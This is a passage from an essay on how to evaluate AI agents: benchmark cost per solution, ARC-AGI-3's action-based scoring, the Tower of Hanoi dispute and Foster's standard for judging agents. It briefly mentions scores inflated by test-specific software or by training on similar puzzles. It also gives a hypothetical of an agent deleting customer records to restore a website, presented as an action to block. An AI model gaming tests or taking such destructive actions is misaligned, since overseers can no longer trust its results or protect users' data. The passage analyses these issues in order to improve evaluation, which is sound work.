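| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116.28 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240.43 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95.01 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37.42 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $311.71 | $14.84 |

(The figure for GLM uses standard prices. A subscription made it cheaper in practice.)

DeepSeek's model cost less per solved problem, but GPT-6 Astra solved 22 more problems for an extra $79. Most physicists would choose Astra for those additional solutions, and because a user of DeepSeek's model would have to find out which 23 answers were wrong.

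Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers disagreed with the experts' solutions, but the experts then found errors in their own work. Scores can also be too high, since a matching answer can come from faulty reasoning. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, warns that numerical agreement alone does not establish a valid argument. Aristotle's sick person, who chose the right food by a false syllogism, would have passed a test that checked only answers.

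Time can matter as much as money. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 came first with a score of 65 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. According to O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. O'Shei considers it suitable for overnight work but not for tasks where a person is waiting for a reply.

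Prices also change, so a score reported without a price can quickly become outdated. For the same amount of text, Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. The cost of a given score can fall much faster if newer models also need less text to reach it. If that cost fell tenfold a year, a result that costs $26.54 per task would cost about $2.65 after one year and about 27 cents after two, a 100-fold difference that the score alone would not show.

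### A test that counts actions

ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by Chollet, builds efficiency into its scores, in line with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts an agent in unfamiliar games without instructions, so the agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each completed level as

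(human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 20 actions and the agent needs 40, the agent scores 25%. An agent that finished every level with twice as many actions as the baseline would have a success rate of 100% but a score of 25%.

Only actions that change the game count, so the formula doesn't penalise an agent for thinking. ARC Prize reports the cost separately. The table gives results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while in the other it also keeps its earlier reasoning.

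| Reasoning effort | Score, notes only | Score, reasoning kept | Cost, notes only | Cost, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

More effort made Astra's runs cheaper, because it finished the games in fewer actions and so had to think fewer times. Thinking less to save on the budget can therefore use more of it.

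The set-up made an even bigger difference to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 7.8% on the standard test, which discarded its reasoning after every action. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Like the forgetful mice in the maze films, the model may have been reasoning sensibly with what it could remember, although in its case the test caused the forgetting.

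Chollet replied that test-takers may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and the cost. He ruled out software built specifically for this test. With such software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the software's designers knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the credit for the 97.1% belongs to the designers, as it does with Russell and Norvig's clock.

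Preparation can also improve a score without special software. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, four months after every leading model had scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles, and reports much smaller gains on a private set of puzzle games. Chollet's formula would count such training as experience and lower the model's score for it, but ARC-AGI-3 scoring does not.

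ARC Prize also runs contests in which each entrant has the same fixed computing budget, listed in ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the contest on ARC-AGI-2, an older test with static puzzles, scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. These contests come close to the comparison that Russell and Subramanian recommend, because they compare the success rates of programs with the same resources.

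### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A test can also limit an agent by asking for a very long answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave language models increasingly large puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold discs temporarily. The player must move one disc at a time and may not put a larger disc on a smaller one.

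To move N discs, the player moves the top N − 1 out of the way, then the largest disc, then the other N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N discs take at least 2^N − 1 moves. Eight discs take 255 moves, ten take 1,023, and 15 take 32,767.

The models began to fail at seven or eight discs. They also wrote less when the puzzles became too hard. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as evidence of a limit on reasoning.

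*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) offers another explanation, that a model may know the solution but be unable to write it all out. Suppose each move takes ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and a model can write 64,000 tokens. It could list the 4,095 moves for 12 discs but not the 8,191 for 13. When the critics instead asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models succeeded nearly every time, using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

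Shojaee and colleagues reply that the failures happened well within the models' limits. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and with ten discs it came within the first 100 or so. A limit on length can't explain errors that early. The researchers also removed puzzles with more than 12 discs from the experiment.

The critics' better point is that a single wrong move fails the whole list. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, will complete eight discs in 77% of attempts, ten discs in only 36%, and 15 almost never. Its success rate would fall because of occasional errors, even though it had the right method throughout. But the models in the experiment made errors far more often than once in 1,000 moves, so this explains only part of their failures.

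Asking for a program changes the test by removing the long list and giving the model an option it didn't have before. Success shows that the model can state the method, though it may be repeating a program from memory, since many textbooks print one for this puzzle. It doesn't show that the model can follow the method for hundreds of steps.

The second criticism concerned River Crossing, a puzzle about getting groups across a river in a small boat. Some versions in the experiment had no solution. If the test counts only solutions, every agent scores zero on these versions, even one that gives the best available answer, which is that the puzzle is impossible. A grader would still have to check any claim that a puzzle is impossible. In one part of TheoPhysEval, GPT-6 Astra rejected two solvable problems as impossible.

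*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports follow-up tests on both puzzles. The models still had trouble at around eight discs even when they could work in smaller steps, so answer length was not the whole problem. With River Crossing, they solved very large puzzles when the tests included only solvable ones. The first result supports Shojaee and colleagues, and the second supports their critics. All these scores come from 2025 models and are weak evidence about current ones.

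The dispute also showed that a longer task isn't necessarily harder. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, but a puzzle with a short solution may require a long search. The Center for AI Safety likewise found that agents did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer.

### Judging an agent by what it knew and could spend

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (October 2026), the computer scientist Ian Foster proposes a standard under which an agent can fail and still have behaved correctly, if the failure was reasonable given its information and resources. An agent also decides how much computation, money and human attention to use on a goal and how much risk to take, so the standard has to cover those decisions as well as the agent's answer.

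Foster lists several ways to make this precise. One is regret, the gap between an agent's results and those of the best policy with full information. In the rescue case, the hiker is within reach 40% of the time, so a team that knew the hiker's location would succeed that often. Team 1's method succeeds 30% of the time, so its regret is 10 percentage points. But the team had no way to get the missing information, so regret alone can't show whether its failure was reasonable.

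Another is a satisficing threshold, a level of success that is good enough given the agent's resources. Foster doesn't give a rule for choosing the level, which again leaves open where a required success rate comes from.

Foster also wants some outcomes to be off limits whatever the agent's goal or budget. Suppose an agent has ten minutes to get a website working again, and the only repair it can find in that time deletes the customer records. That may be the best way to restore the site, but the agent should leave the site down and ask for help. Foster recommends a separate safeguard that blocks such actions, because nobody can check in advance every plan an agent might make.

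### Finding out why an agent failed

Anyone trying to repair an agent needs to know whether it could have made a better choice. TheoPhysEval includes failures of very different kinds, all of which cost the agent one point:

- Two agents used formulas for five-dimensional space in a problem about four dimensions. The problem stated the number of dimensions, so they had the information they needed to avoid the mistake.
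- Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to one problem because it repeatedly reached its output limit. It solved the same problem in another run without web access, so the problem was not beyond its abilities.
- No agent could work out which equation had produced a certain curve. The person who set the problem had started from the equation, and the solution stretched the meaning of some terms in the question. This failure reveals little about how well the agents reasoned.

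A researcher can investigate a failure by running the same agent again. If the agent succeeds in 12 of 20 further attempts on the same budget, it could have done better the first time. If it always fails with $5 but usually succeeds with $50, the smaller budget was probably too small. If it fails at every budget, it may lack some knowledge or skill, or the task may be impossible.

Records of an agent's reasoning can narrow this down. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts at ARC-AGI-3 by two earlier models. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never inferred that it should line up the container before using the paint. In another game, GPT-5.5 wasted its actions because it misidentified the game as Breakout,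 in which a player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks.

More money or information might not have helped Opus 4.7, which already had both clues and failed to combine them. Whether it could have done better depends on what one treats as fixed. A customer can't change the model and may have to choose another for such games. Its developers can retrain it, so for them its failure to combine the clues is a fault to correct, even if the model couldn't have chosen better without retraining.
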